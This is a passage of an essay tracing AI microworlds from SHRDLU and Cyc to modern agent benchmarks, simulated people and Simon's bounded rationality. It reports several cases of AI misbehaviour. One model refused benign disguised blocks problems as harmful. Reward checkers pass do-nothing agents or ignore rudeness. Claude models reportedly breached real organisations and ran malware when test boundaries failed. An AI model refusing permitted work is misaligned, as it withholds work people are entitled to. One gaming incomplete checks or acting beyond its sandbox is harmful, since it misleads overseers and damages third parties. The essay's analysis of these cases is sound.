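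Language models have since weakened the claim that computers cannot acquire this kind of knowledge. Current ones can answer simple questions about the nickel and the kite, although nobody typed in Charniak's list. He was right that the facts were missing from the story, but most of them appear in some form in a very large collection of other texts. Schuering and Schmid are more cautious in *What Can Computers Do Now?*, their 2024 reassessment of Dreyfus. They think systems that combine learning with explicit rules have come closer to disproving Dreyfus on common sense, but that these systems display it without really understanding anything. They also note that common sense has no official definition, so it is hard to say when a machine has achieved it. But a lack of knowledge now looks like a large part of the reason programs of the 1970s could not read a children's story.

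### Dreyfus and the whole way of life

Hubert Dreyfus believed that the trouble went deeper than missing facts. He had been criticising AI since 1965, and he turned to microworlds in *From micro-worlds to knowledge representation* (Dreyfus, 1981). His case draws on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, and its main steps are these:

1. In a microworld, each item has whatever meaning the programmer's definitions give it. A block is a block regardless of what anyone wants to do with it.
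2. In ordinary life, things have meaning through their place in what people do. A hammer is fully a hammer only where there are nails, planks and things to build.
3. Activities such as buying are like this too. Buying involves money, shops, wanting, owning and giving, and each of these involves further activities.
4. Somebody who cuts buying out of this setting and represents it separately does not get a small piece of ordinary life. The result is something different with the same name.
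5. Putting many such pieces together does not restore what each of them lost, so a collection of microworlds cannot add up to the everyday world.

Dreyfus accepted that ordinary life has parts, such as the business world and the theatre world. But he argued that the people in them already share a wider world, and that business is a specialized development of things they could already do. A program that starts with business or blocks has no wider world to build on.

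He applied this to the fable of the fox and the crow, for which Minsky and Papert had wanted a small theory of flattery. As Donahue explains the objection, a compliment becomes flattery only in relation to the rest of language and life, so a microworld could not include flattery without including everything else.

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, agreed that SHRDLU did not understand the word "own". He suggested in 1977 that a program would understand it if the program could, for example, remember how it got a box, check for a receipt, and respond differently to requests to move other people's boxes. Dreyfus thought the program would also have to understand that it could not own anything, because it was not a member of the community in which owning makes sense.

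Simon's program would still do much better than SHRDLU at leaving other people's property alone, which is what matters for many purposes. Simon and Dreyfus disagreed partly because Simon cared about what a program could do, while Dreyfus was asking what it would take for the program to mean by "own" what people mean.

Dreyfus also denied that the background to ordinary life is a long list of facts at all, which takes his argument beyond the complaint about missing knowledge. In his 1998 lecture he gave the example of water. Very young children know a great deal about it without having a theory of it. They have acquired a set of skills by splashing, pouring and spilling it many times. In their joint article, Dreyfus and Dreyfus blame a philosophical tradition running from Socrates and Plato to AI, which assumes that understanding a domain means having a theory of it, made up of elements that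 mean the same thing in any context. If they are right, extending Charniak's list is the wrong way to give a program everyday understanding.

The weakest part of Dreyfus's argument is the claim that buying depends on the "whole" background. A tourist can buy bread in a country whose laws and language she does not know. Dreyfus could correctly reply that she brings a similar way of life with her, but the example still shows that a person can lack much of the background and still be buying. Dreyfus does not specify how much. A vending machine also sells chocolate without understanding what selling is, because the people around it understand that.

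### Papert, Minsky and the neural networks

The fiercest reply, Papert's January 1968 memo *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, came before the essay on microworlds. It attacked papers that Dreyfus had published in 1965 and 1967, so it does not cover the argument about buying and owning, though some of its complaints still apply. Papert charged that when one method failed, Dreyfus concluded that no method could succeed. For example, Dreyfus worried about how long a computer would take to find an item in a long list, as if it had to check every item in turn.

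Papert also thought Dreyfus asked questions that had no useful answer, such as whether computers can play chess. Some computers play chess to some degree, and Papert wanted to know how well, and on how large a machine. Dreyfus's theory, he wrote, "takes account of no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'". He also reported that a chess program had beaten Dreyfus while one of the papers was in press. Papert argued that even if machines have a limit, knowing this does not help researchers unless someone can say where it is. The same objection applies to the claim that buying depends on a whole way of life. Dreyfus's early predictions about particular skills such as chess have held up poorly, as Papert expected, but a program's win at chess does not test whether microworlds can be combined to cover ordinary life.

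Minsky proposed the frame as an answer to the problem of context in "A Framework for Representing Knowledge" (1974). A frame, which is unrelated to the frame problem, is a data structure for a familiar kind of situation, such as a child's birthday party. It has slots for things like the guest of honour, the presents and the food, and many slots have a default value that the program assumes until it learns otherwise. When the program reads that it is Jack's birthday and that the girls are going to buy presents, it can use the frame to infer that the presents are for Jack.

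Minsky conceded part of Dreyfus's point by treating a sentence as something that makes sense only within a situation, but he assumed that situations come in reusable packages, called frames. Dreyfus responded with the example of Jack's kite. The fact that Jack will not want a second kite does not seem to belong in a frame for birthdays, household objects or presents. The program also has to choose the right frame, and Penny's remark could come under shopping, presents or advice between friends.

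By the early 1990s many researchers had moved from hand-written symbols to neural networks, which learn from examples and do not need a programmer's theory of the subject. *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992) welcomes this change but predicts that the common-sense problem will return. A network has to treat new cases like old ones of the same type, and somebody has to decide what counts as the same type. The paper recounts what it calls a legend about an army project to recognise tanks hidden among trees. The network did well on the original photographs, including some it had not seen in training, but failed completely on new ones. The tank pictures had been taken on a sunny day and the others on a cloudy day, and the network had learned to detect shadows.

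They concluded that a network would need a brain's size, structure and social upbringing to generalise as people do. That was too strong, since language models now generalise in recognisably human ways across many subjects without any of these. The tank story is still a useful warning about tests. The photographs held back from training shared the same accidental difference in weather, so good results on them did not show how the network would perform in the woods on another day.

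### Two insiders change their minds

Winograd's doubts were especially credible because he had built the most admired microworld program. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), he and Fernando Flores argued that computers cannot understand language in the way people do. In one of their examples, a person asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator. Another person says yes and, when asked where, replies that it is in the cells of the eggplant. The answer is true but useless to someone who is thirsty, though it would help someone trying to find out why things in the refrigerator were getting damp. Whether there is "water" depends on why the person is asking, which a list of the refrigerator's contents does not include.

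A programmer decides in advance which objects and properties a program will represent, and the program can work only within that choice. Winograd and Flores called this "blindness". If the choice is a bad one, the program cannot represent the situation differently. They also saw language as a way of making commitments. A program that prints "I promise" has not made a commitment, because it cannot be held to the promise as a person can.

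Winograd and Flores wanted designers to give up on machines that understand and instead make tools that help people deal with each other. Flores's company sold one such tool, The Coordinator, which sorted messages into types such as requests and promises. The sociologist Lucy Suchman later criticised it for forcing office conversation into a small set of categories, a criticism close to the one Winograd and Flores had made of AI.

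Dreyfus and Dreyfus cite Winograd as a researcher who abandoned AI when the common-sense problem remained unsolved. His change of mind does not prove that the problem is insoluble. But he knew exactly how much of SHRDLU's apparent understanding came from his own choices about what to include, and he no longer believed that adding more would produce real understanding.

Philip Agre, who took his doctorate at MIT in the 1980s, was more interested in why researchers found the omissions so hard to see. In "Toward a Critical Technical Practice" (1997), he blamed much of the difficulty on AI's vocabulary. Researchers give ordinary words such as "planning" formal definitions that are precise enough to program, while the words' everyday meanings make the programs seem relevant to human life. Researchers can switch between the two meanings without noticing.

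In the technical sense, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. But people also get things done through habit, improvisation, help from others and a sensible arrangement of the room. When researchers call all orderly behaviour "planning", they overlook these alternatives. They assume that a cook who works smoothly through a recipe must have a plan in her head, and that a robot that cannot do the same needs a better planner. They therefore treat evidence against the idea as a reason to do more of the same work. Agre was writing partly about himself, since he had learned this way of thinking so thoroughly that for some time he found it hard to read philosophy or social science in any other way.

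The word "own" in SHRDLU also makes it easy to assume that the program understands ownership. McDermott had made a similar complaint in 1976, when he advised programmers to give their procedures meaningless names and see whether the procedures still seemed intelligent.

Agre also tried a different approach with David Chapman in Pengi, a program that played a video game in which a penguin pushes blocks of ice and tries to escape from bees. Pengi represented things by their role in what it was doing, such as "the block I am pushing", rather than keeping a permanent name for every block. According to Donahue, Dreyfus later saw promise in Agre's approach because it allowed for the idea that even with nails and planks around, a hammer is not a hammer until somebody has a reason to use it. However, Pengi still operated within a game, and its reasons for acting came from the game's rules.

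### Microworlds as fictions

Donahue doubts that the microworld programme failed at all. He cites the AI researcher Yorick Wilks, who observed in 1975 that researchers in the field kept becoming enthusiastic about methods and then dropping them without clearly proving them wrong. SHRDLU did what Winograd built it to do, and then researchers' interests changed. Donahue prefers to see a microworld as a fiction, like a novel or a game. A novel leaves out nearly everything, and readers do not regard this as a defect. He thinks the mistake was to see a microworld as a rough copy of reality that would improve as it grew.

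He supports this with the text adventure games of the 1970s and 1980s, some of which came from the same MIT circles as the early AI programs. The designers of *Zork*, one of these games, had to decide what it means for one thing to contain another. Passengers can sit in an inflatable raft, but if a player deflates the raft and puts it in a knapsack, the passengers should not end up in the knapsack too. Minsky had also worried about containment, but the game designers only needed a world consistent enough for the player to keep believing in it.

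Comparing a microworld to a novel explains why SHRDLU's conversation still impresses people who know how little lies behind it. The comparison is less convincing as a defence of the original programme. Minsky and Papert asked for money to build systems that would eventually deal with the real world, and the microworlds of the 1970s did not lead to any. Nobody proved that more microworlds would have failed, but nobody could have, since another could always be added. The comparison is also limited because readers know that a novel is fiction, supply what it leaves out, and do not expect to use the things it describes in the real world.

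When the sociologist Harry Collins tried to turn a crystallographer's skill into an expert system, he noticed how much unstated knowledge people supply. The crystallographer explained his work much as a textbook would. When Collins watched him, he saw that the work also depended on things such as knowing exactly how to hit a machine to make it start. Nobody had thought of this as knowledge, and it would not have gone into the program. In *Artificial Experts* (1990), Collins concluded that machines can still work well wherever people have already made their own behaviour machine-like. If a setting has strict enough rules, people keep their own behaviour within a microworld, so the program does not have to deal with anything outside it.

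## From hand-written ontologies to simulated environments for trained systems

Most of the world does not have such strict rules, so a program needs another way to handle what its designers left out. From the 1980s onwards, researchers tried writing down far more knowledge, building robots that kept no internal description of the world, and letting programs learn from data. Each approach got further than SHRDLU in some respect but still relied on its own simplification.

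### Cyc and its microtheories

In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to type in by hand the everyday knowledge that Charniak had found missing from his stories. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives some examples: nobody eats while asleep; a person's nose is normally visible, but the heart is not; half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Encyclopedias leave out such facts because readers would find them insulting.

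Lenat's staff found these facts by reading ordinary sentences and looking for places where the writer had relied on the reader's common sense. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, describe a sentence in which someone leads a horse into a barn while "its head" is still wet. The reader knows that "its" refers to the horse. If "head" is changed to "roof", "its" refers to the barn. From this the staff would record that horses have heads and barns do not, extend the first statement to animals in general, and add that two horses never share a head.

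At first all these statements went into one large pool, where they contradicted each other. For example, the statement that you can see people's noses is false in a dark room. Lenat therefore divided Cyc into contexts, or microtheories, which are sets of statements that share background assumptions, such as that there is enough light and that everyone present is healthy and awake. In the *Star Wars* context, Cyc can name several Jedi, while in the real-world context it answers that there are none. Almost every statement is true only by default, so Cyc collects arguments for and against an answer and usually prefers the more specific ones. If Fred is a Spaniard, he probably speaks Spanish at home. But if he lives in Vitoria, where (in this example) most people speak Basque at home, Cyc concludes that he probably speaks Basque.

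Cyc's approach is close to what Minsky and Papert proposed in 1970, and Donahue sees Cyc as a continuation of the microworlds. Lenat gave up looking for a single correct theory of time, space or causation and settled for microtheories that covered the common cases. Each microtheory is still a simplified account that holds only under its assumptions, and Cyc needs a way to select the ones that apply.

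Cyc also tested Minsky and Papert's estimate that fewer than a million statements would be enough. By 1995, after 100 person-years of work, it had about a million hand-written statements. By 2023, after 2,000 person-years, it had tens of millions, organized with about 10,000 named contexts. Lenat and Marcus conceded that its knowledge was still often not deep or broad enough.

Combinatorial explosion also remained a problem. Cyc had a general theorem prover that could in principle work on any question, but it used the prover only as a last resort. Lenat's team noticed that the prover had timed out on more than a million queries in a row. They switched it off, and the only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster. Cyc instead uses over 1,100 specialised reasoners, including one that only balances chemical equations.

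People can inspect Cyc's reasoning because the system can print every step behind an answer and the origin of each fact. It can also find errors in a database, such as a hiring date that comes before the employee's date of birth. But *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper* (2018) says that queries in ordinary language never quite match Cyc's precise concepts. Yuxi Liu's *Obituary for Cyc* (2025) puts the project's cost at 200 million dollars and calls it a failure. Liu found no evidence of general intelligence in Cyc and partly blamed the secrecy of Lenat's company, which also makes the company's claims difficult to check.

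### Robots without a model

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought the internal description itself was the mistake. In *New Approaches to Robotics* (1991), he looked back at Shakey, a robot the Stanford Research Institute built around 1970. Shakey moved through specially prepared rooms containing large painted blocks and wedges. A separate computer analysed the pictures from its camera and added what it found to a model written in formal logic, which the planner used.

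Brooks objected that the people who prepared such a problem had already done the hard part. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he discussed a standard puzzle in which a program has to reach some bananas. The programmer's description of the room includes the facts that a person can sit on a chair or stand on it. A real room contains thousands of other details. Once the programmer has picked out the few that matter, the program has only a little searching left to do.

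His own robots had layers of simple behaviour, each connecting sensors fairly directly to motors. In one robot, the lowest layer steered away from obstacles, the second made the robot wander, and the third made it head for distant places. The upper layers could override the lower ones, but the lowest kept working regardless, so the robot still avoided people who walked in front of it. Another robot, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from desks around the laboratory. It picked up cans without a plan. Its hand closed whenever something broke a beam of light between the fingers, so it would also have closed if a person had put the can there.

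These robots kept no description of the world that could go out of date, and they worked in ordinary offices with people moving about, which neither SHRDLU nor Shakey could have done. But they were suited to tasks where the sensors could detect everything that mattered at the time. Nobody could tell Herbert, for example, that there were more cans upstairs. The philosopher William Rapaport, in his notes on Brooks, objects that memory, reasoning and taking advice all require concepts, and therefore representations.

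The designers now made their choices through the sensors and reflexes. Brooks co-founded the company that launched the Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002. Early Roombas could detect walls, stairs and dirt, but not dog mess, and some spread it through the house. In 2021 the company began selling a model with a camera and software trained to recognise it.

### Learning the categories

NELL, an early program from Carnegie Mellon University that learned from data, still used a programmer's list of categories. Learning from data had been expected to make such lists unnecessary. NELL read web pages and collected millions of facts, which it sorted into encyclopedia-like categories such as foods and sports. According to Donahue, a single mistake, such as filing browser cookies with baked ones, could spread until NELL's facts about baking and computing were thoroughly mixed up. People had to correct the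 errors.

A language model does not need such categories. During training it adjusts billions of numbers to predict the next piece of a text, and it can come to represent anything that helps with this, so nobody has to decide in advance whether dampness belongs on the list. This broadens coverage much more than Cyc ever did, but people can no longer read the ontology. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) points out that these models' knowledge of the world is mostly implicit, and calls for a new explicit collection of knowledge.

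The one remaining simplification was the objective, since predicting text is a proxy for being useful. To train a model to complete tasks, developers need a way to decide whether it has completed them. This is hard in open conversation, where many different replies can be good, but in a microworld the designer can define the right answer in advance.

### The microworlds return

In the mid-2010s several large laboratories went back to small artificial worlds for this reason. Facebook's bAbI simulated people called John and Mary who walked around a house and passed each other footballs and cakes. A program read a record of these events and answered questions, such as where the football was. The types of question included counting, negation and combining two facts. A later Facebook project, CommAI, cited SHRDLU and used commands about red and blue blocks.

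In 2016, OpenAI released Gym, which gave many games and control problems the same interface. The program sends an action, and the environment returns an observation, a number called the reward, and a signal for whether the attempt is over. In one of the simplest environments, a pole stands on a cart. The observation is four numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and speed of turning. The program can push the cart left or right, and it receives a reward of 1 for every step before the pole tips too far. Its objective is to maximise the total reward.

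Microsoft's TextWorld (2018) generated text adventures in which a player had to find ingredients and cook a meal from a recipe. Its designers could add rooms, objects and words as they liked, and hoped that programs would learn common sense by playing.

Donahue remarks that none of these projects aimed at anything Winograd had not already achieved. That description fits the worlds, but these programs had to learn their own procedures, whereas Winograd wrote SHRDLU's himself.

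*Intelligence without Robots*, Oren Etzioni's reply to Brooks, is a better precedent for current systems. Etzioni accepted that researchers should study complete agents in real environments, but argued that the environments did not have to be physical. An operating system or a database would do, and would be cheaper and easier to experiment with than a robot. Many of the environments that companies now use for language-model agents are also software, in which the agent edits files, runs programs, fills in web forms or changes records.

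### A simulated shop, step by step

τ-bench, which the company Sierra published in 2024 and extended as τ²-bench in 2025, is a good example. Developers use it mainly for testing, but an environment for training has the same parts. In the retail version, the agent works for an online shop.

- **State.** A database holds 500 customers, 50 types of product and 1,000 orders. The state also includes the conversation so far. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see.
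- **Actions.** The agent can send the customer a message or use one of 15 tools, which do things like look up an order, cancel it or exchange an item. It also has a written policy. For example, it must list the details of a change and get the customer's agreement before making it.
- **Checker.** When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one that the designers say should result. It also checks that the agent's messages contain any information the customer needed, such as the amount of a refund.
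- **Reward.** Each check gives 1 or 0, and the reward is the two multiplied together.

Suppose a customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with louder keys. The agent finds the order, checks that the shop has delivered it, looks up the keyboards in stock, proposes one, waits for the customer to agree and makes the exchange. The reward is 1 if the right keyboard is now in the database, even if the agent was rude or made the exchange without asking, because neither changes the final database.

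In one common method of training, the model attempts the same task several times, and the method compares each reward with the average. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25. The successful attempts get 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and the others get −0.25. Training then makes the choices in the first group more likely and those in the second less likely. A polite success and a rude one both get +0.75, so this signal gives the model no reason to prefer politeness. (What happens when training pushes hard on a score that leaves something out is a large subject in itself.)

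The checker can also score a task wrongly. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent that did nothing would pass 38 per cent of the tasks in τ-bench's airline version. In those tasks the customer asks for something the policy forbids, so the database should end up unchanged. A checker can also reject a valid solution. When the AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it described a τ²-bench task in which a customer's cheap ticket did not allow changes. The answer key called for a refusal. The model instead upgraded the ticket and then changed the flight, which the policy allowed, but the checker counted this as a failure.

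Sierra's researchers also measured how often an agent succeeds on all of several attempts at the same task. An agent with a 90 per cent chance of success on each attempt succeeds eight times in a row only 43 per cent of the time, and an agent serving a shop's customers would have to repeat a task more than eight times.

### Back to the blocks

Researchers have also tested language models on the blocks world, the original microworld. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on 600 problems with three to five blocks in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*. The prompt explained the actions and their preconditions, and a separate program checked each plan. Given one worked example, GPT-4 solved 34 per cent of the problems.

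"Mystery Blocksworld" disguises Blocksworld problems by changing the names, so that picking up a block becomes attacking it, and a block resting on another "craves" it. A classical planner handles the two versions identically because it uses only their formal structure. GPT-4's success rate fell to 4 per cent on the disguised problems, and to 2 per cent when random strings replaced the names, so its earlier successes had apparently depended a good deal on familiar words.

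By September 2024 this had begun to change. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. It solved 98 per cent of the ordinary problems, 53 per cent of the mystery ones and 37 per cent of those with random names. On harder problems, with 6 to 20 blocks and plans of at least 20 steps, it managed only 24 per cent. When the researchers made a goal impossible, it usually produced a plan anyway. (Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to attempt the mystery problems at all and said that answering would be harmful, perhaps because of all the attacking.)

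These results are now out of date. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated new problems, some with hundreds of blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. They also made disguised versions by replacing every name with a random string. The models had no access to other software, and the planner had 30 minutes for each problem.

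| System | Solved out of 45, ordinary names | Solved out of 45, disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 31 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 29 | 29 |

The two newest models beat a planner that had won an international competition, and disguising the names barely hurt them. One reason is that the disguise no longer hides the blocks world well. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it consistently recognised the blocks world from its structure, so it could use whatever it had learned about stacking blocks. It never recognised the four other kinds of problem in the same study, yet with disguised names it solved only 4, 1, 1 and 1 fewer out of 45. These results are better evidence that the model seems able to plan from a bare list of preconditions and effects.

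On blocks it often used a cruder form of the rule described earlier, moving everything to the table and then building from the bottom up. The planner runs on one processor core and usually takes seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 alone requires more than 1,000 gigabytes of specialised memory. Combining the two approaches can help. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), GPT-5.4 solved every mystery problem when it worked through a formal planning language, but did much worse across the tests without one. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97 per cent with or without the language.

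### Worlds with unknown rules

Unlike all these tests, ARC-AGI-3, which the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, does not give the model the rules. It consists of small interactive games without instructions, so a player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games, and the score takes into account how many actions a player needs.

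At the release, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score of any leading model, 0.37 per cent, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. The April revision gave the best score as 0.50 per cent, by Claude Opus 4.6. The foundation's report *Claude Opus 5*, dated 24 July, gave a verified score of 30.16 per cent.

The September figures depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and manages what the model sees and remembers. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model and produces the figure the foundation uses for comparisons. On the same day, the model scored 99.9 per cent with the foundation's Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

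Within six months of March, it was clear that such models could learn an unfamiliar world by trying things out. The jump from 62.7 to 99.9 per cent shows that the score depends on both the model and its harness. The games are still microworlds, because their rules are hidden but complete and fixed, and the program that runs each game can determine with certainty when the player has won. The foundation does not claim that the result amounts to general intelligence.

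### Code that passes and code that people want

Software can show the difference between passing an automatic check and doing the job, because the same code can be both tested automatically and judged by a person. For *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (August 2025), METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, gave 18 real tasks from open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model's code passed the projects' tests 38 per cent of the time, but none of it was fit to merge into the project as it stood. Some of it lacked documentation or tests of its own, and some was badly formatted or hard to maintain. METR estimated that a person would need 20 to 30 minutes to fix a typical solution that had passed, about a third of the time an experienced developer needed for the whole task.

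That was a small sample and an old model. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), METR asked maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test. The solutions came from models released between 2024 and late 2025. The maintainers would have rejected about half of those that passed the automatic tests. METR adjusted for the reviewers' inconsistency, since they also turned down about a third of the human-written solutions that the projects had accepted.

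The study shows that anyone who treats the share of passed tests as the share of usable work will considerably overestimate how much is usable. The tests check whether the code behaves correctly in certain cases, but leave out whether the next person can understand it. The study does not rule out that the models could have written acceptable code if they had received comments and a chance to revise, as human contributors usually do.

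### Simulated people

Researchers also build microworlds that simulate people. Holme and Tsvetkova (2025), in *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences*, trace the practice back to the 1950s. They quote Edward Feigenbaum, who wrote in 1963 that a computer simulation of behaviour "will not operate if you forget anything". A simulation will fail if its program is missing a step, but it will still run with most other omissions, and a well-known simulation from a few years later shows why.

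In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of agent on a grid and let each one move if too few of its neighbours were of its own kind. Even when the agents were content to be in a local minority, the grid separated into blocks of one kind. The model produces this result without house prices, laws or landlords. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Agent Simulation to Social Simulator*, point out that Schelling used no data to set his agents' preferences and that his model describes no particular city. The model is useful for showing that mild preferences can be enough to produce segregation, but not for predicting what will happen in a real neighbourhood.

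Language models make it possible to fill such worlds with agents that talk. *Generative Agents* (Park et al., 2023) put 25 of them in a simulated small town. The researchers gave one agent the idea of a Valentine's Day party, the agents passed the invitation around, and five of them turned up at the right time. Human judges rated how believable the agents' answers were. Fictional characters can be believable too, so these ratings don't show whether the agents respond as actual people would. Anyone who wants to use the agents in place of people needs to know that.

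Park and colleagues tested that in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered a long social survey as that person. The agents matched their person's answers 69 per cent of the time. People are not entirely consistent either, and when the same participants took the survey again two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers 81 per cent of the time. The researchers divided the first figure by the second:

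0.69 / 0.81 ≈ 0.85

An agent given only the person's age, sex and similar details scored 0.71 on the same scale, so the interview raised the score, but by less than a reader might infer from the headline figure.

Later results were less encouraging. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins*, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies on real people and on agents built from those people's earlier answers. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between a person's response and the agent's was only about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The agents' answers also varied less than the people's did. The two studies measured different things, and a correlation can be low even when many answers agree. Still, a company or government would want to ask such agents about something new, and the second study is closer to that use. An agent whose answers are too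 close to the typical one will be least accurate for people with unusual circumstances, who may be the ones a new policy affects most.

### When the boundary fails

To test a model's hacking skills, testers give it computers to break into on a network that is supposed to have no way out. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and one used only internally, had breached three real organisations during such tests. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that the misconfigured tests dated back to April, and that malware from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems.

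The designers' description of the test did not match the actual network, much as a database does not match the scene when a camera misses a block. According to the description, every computer within reach was part of the exercise. SHRDLU's mistakes could not hurt anybody, because nothing connected its blocks to real ones. A software environment lacks this protection because the computers in a test respond to the same commands as the computers in an office, so an action that earns a reward in the test is a break-in when the system takes it on a computer outside the test.

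## Why organisations work with simplified models of people

Herbert Simon studied organisations for about twenty years before he helped found AI. As a student in 1935, he looked at how Milwaukee ran its playgrounds. The school board organised the activities, the city's public works department maintained the grounds, and the two argued about how to divide the money. Simon had learned in economics classes that they should compare what an extra dollar would achieve in each use. Nobody was doing this or had the information to do it. Each side pressed for spending on the part of the job it knew. Simon's early books, listed in Floris Heukelom's *What Simon Says* (2007), include one on measuring the work of city governments (1938) and one on staff workloads in a public welfare agency (1941).

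### Good enough, in a world that is mostly empty

Simon called the general condition bounded rationality. People try to act sensibly in pursuit of their goals, but they have limited information, limited time and a limited ability to calculate. The "economic man" of the textbooks has none of these limits. He knows every option and the value U(a) of each option a, and he follows one rule:

choose the option with the largest U(a)

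Simon thought real people more often follow a procedure that he called satisficing:

take the first option for which U(a) ≥ L

L is the aspiration level, the person's standard for what is good enough. People raise it when acceptable options are easy to find and lower it when the search takes a long time.

Suppose a manager has 1,000 job applications and needs ten minutes to read each one. To find the best applicant, she must read them all, which takes about 167 hours. If anybody in the top 5 per cent would do, and the pile is in random order, she can expect to read about 20 applications and finish in under three and a half hours, though she then has only a 1 in 50 chance of hiring the best applicant.

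Satisficing limits how many options a person considers, and people also limit what they consider about each one. In an introduction to the second edition of *Administrative Behavior* (1957), Simon wrote that an administrator knows he is working with a "drastically simplified model" of the real world. He accepts this because he believes the world is "mostly empty", meaning that most facts have no bearing on the decision and that most important chains of cause and effect are short. STRIPS makes a similar assumption when it treats everything not on the two lists as unchanged. This assumption is usually reasonable. A clerk who renews a parking permit can ignore nearly everything about the driver. But occasionally an ignored fact matters, and the clerk cannot tell from the form when one does.

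In a passage reproduced on the quotation website Quotewise, Simon describes two ways of making a decision computable. An analyst can simplify the problem until a computer can find the best decision "in the simplified world!" Or the analyst can give up on finding the best decision, keep more of the real world in the model, and look for one that is good enough. For example, a program can find the shortest possible route for a home-care worker if it assumes that every visit lasts 30 minutes. A supervisor who knows that one client needs an hour on bad days will plan a longer route that the worker can follow. Simon did not think either approach was better in general.

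He also complained in his Nobel lecture that economists had neglected the study of how firms really make decisions. Many of the people who studied this came from sociology, psychology and political science.

### Did AI inherit the aims of the office?

In *AI thinks like a corporation—and that's worrying*, published in The Economist in November 2018, the historian Jonnie Penn argues that AI inherited the aims of corporate and state decision-making. Simon's career is the strongest evidence for this thesis. The article opens by complaining that people discuss AI without its history, although statistics and state control have developed together for hundreds of years.

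Penn's Cambridge dissertation, *Inventing Intelligence*, compares four founders of AI from about 1952 to 1961. Simon fits the thesis well, since Penn traces his work to management science and to operations research, the mathematical study of how to run things like supply lines and factories. The other three fit less neatly. According to Penn, Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early neural network, drew on Friedrich Hayek's economics and on statistics. John McCarthy drew on teaching and on methods for automating the writing of computer code, and Marvin Minsky drew on cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. Penn connects all four to the science that civilians did for the American military during the Cold War. He also argues that comparing minds to computers helped make organising social life with mathematics seem normal.

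Logic was another source. Simon first became famous in AI for a program he wrote with Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw in the mid-1950s. It proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a book two philosophers wrote to put mathematics on a secure footing. Donahue puts language at the centre instead. In his account, McCarthy broke with cybernetics and chose Alan Turing as the field's founding figure because he wanted machines that could speak. Yet Donahue's history also begins in a workplace, the nineteenth-century British textile mills, where it was becoming hard to say how much of the skill belonged to the weaver and how much to the loom.

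Penn is persuasive about where some of AI's methods and much of its money came from, but the thesis is too broad as a claim about the aims of the whole field. Charniak's piggy bank had no obvious use to a corporation, and a method does not have to serve its inventors' purposes. The thesis also isn't needed to explain why organisations like simplified models of people. They would want such models even if AI had come entirely from logic, because they were using them long before computers existed.

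### Two thousand applications

A city housing office might have 300 empty flats and 2,000 families who want one. Reading a family's full file and talking to them takes an hour, so one official would need more than a year to assess them all. Reading a one-page form takes five minutes, so she could get through all 2,000 in about a month.

She also has to compare the families with each other. There are 2,000 × 1,999 / 2 = 1,999,000 possible pairs. A good sorting method needs only about 20,000 comparisons, but it assumes that her judgements are consistent, so that if the Khans need a flat more than the Smiths, and the Smiths more than the Joneses, then the Khans need one more than the Joneses. People comparing illness with overcrowding, and overcrowding with a long wait, are not always this consistent. A points system removes the difficulty. The office gives, say, ten points for each missing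 bedroom and five for each year of waiting, and a computer sorts the totals in a moment. Two officials who read the same form will usually get the same total, whereas two officials who read the same file may well disagree. (Deciding what the points should measure is a separate problem.)

Points also let people who never meet the families supervise the work, since a director can read a table but can't sit in on 2,000 interviews. The historian Theodore Porter, in *Trust in Numbers* (1995), called quantification a "technology of distance". One of his cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and flood defences. In his account, the Corps developed strict rules for weighing costs against benefits less because its engineers believed in them than because railways, power companies and rival agencies attacked its projects. A standard calculation was easier to defend to outsiders than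 an engineer's opinion.

The model tends to contain facts the office has already recorded, because collecting new ones costs money. The office already has everyone's age and address because it needs them for other purposes. It does not know how well people sleep or whether a neighbour frightens them. Finding out would take staff time, and somebody would have to check the answers.

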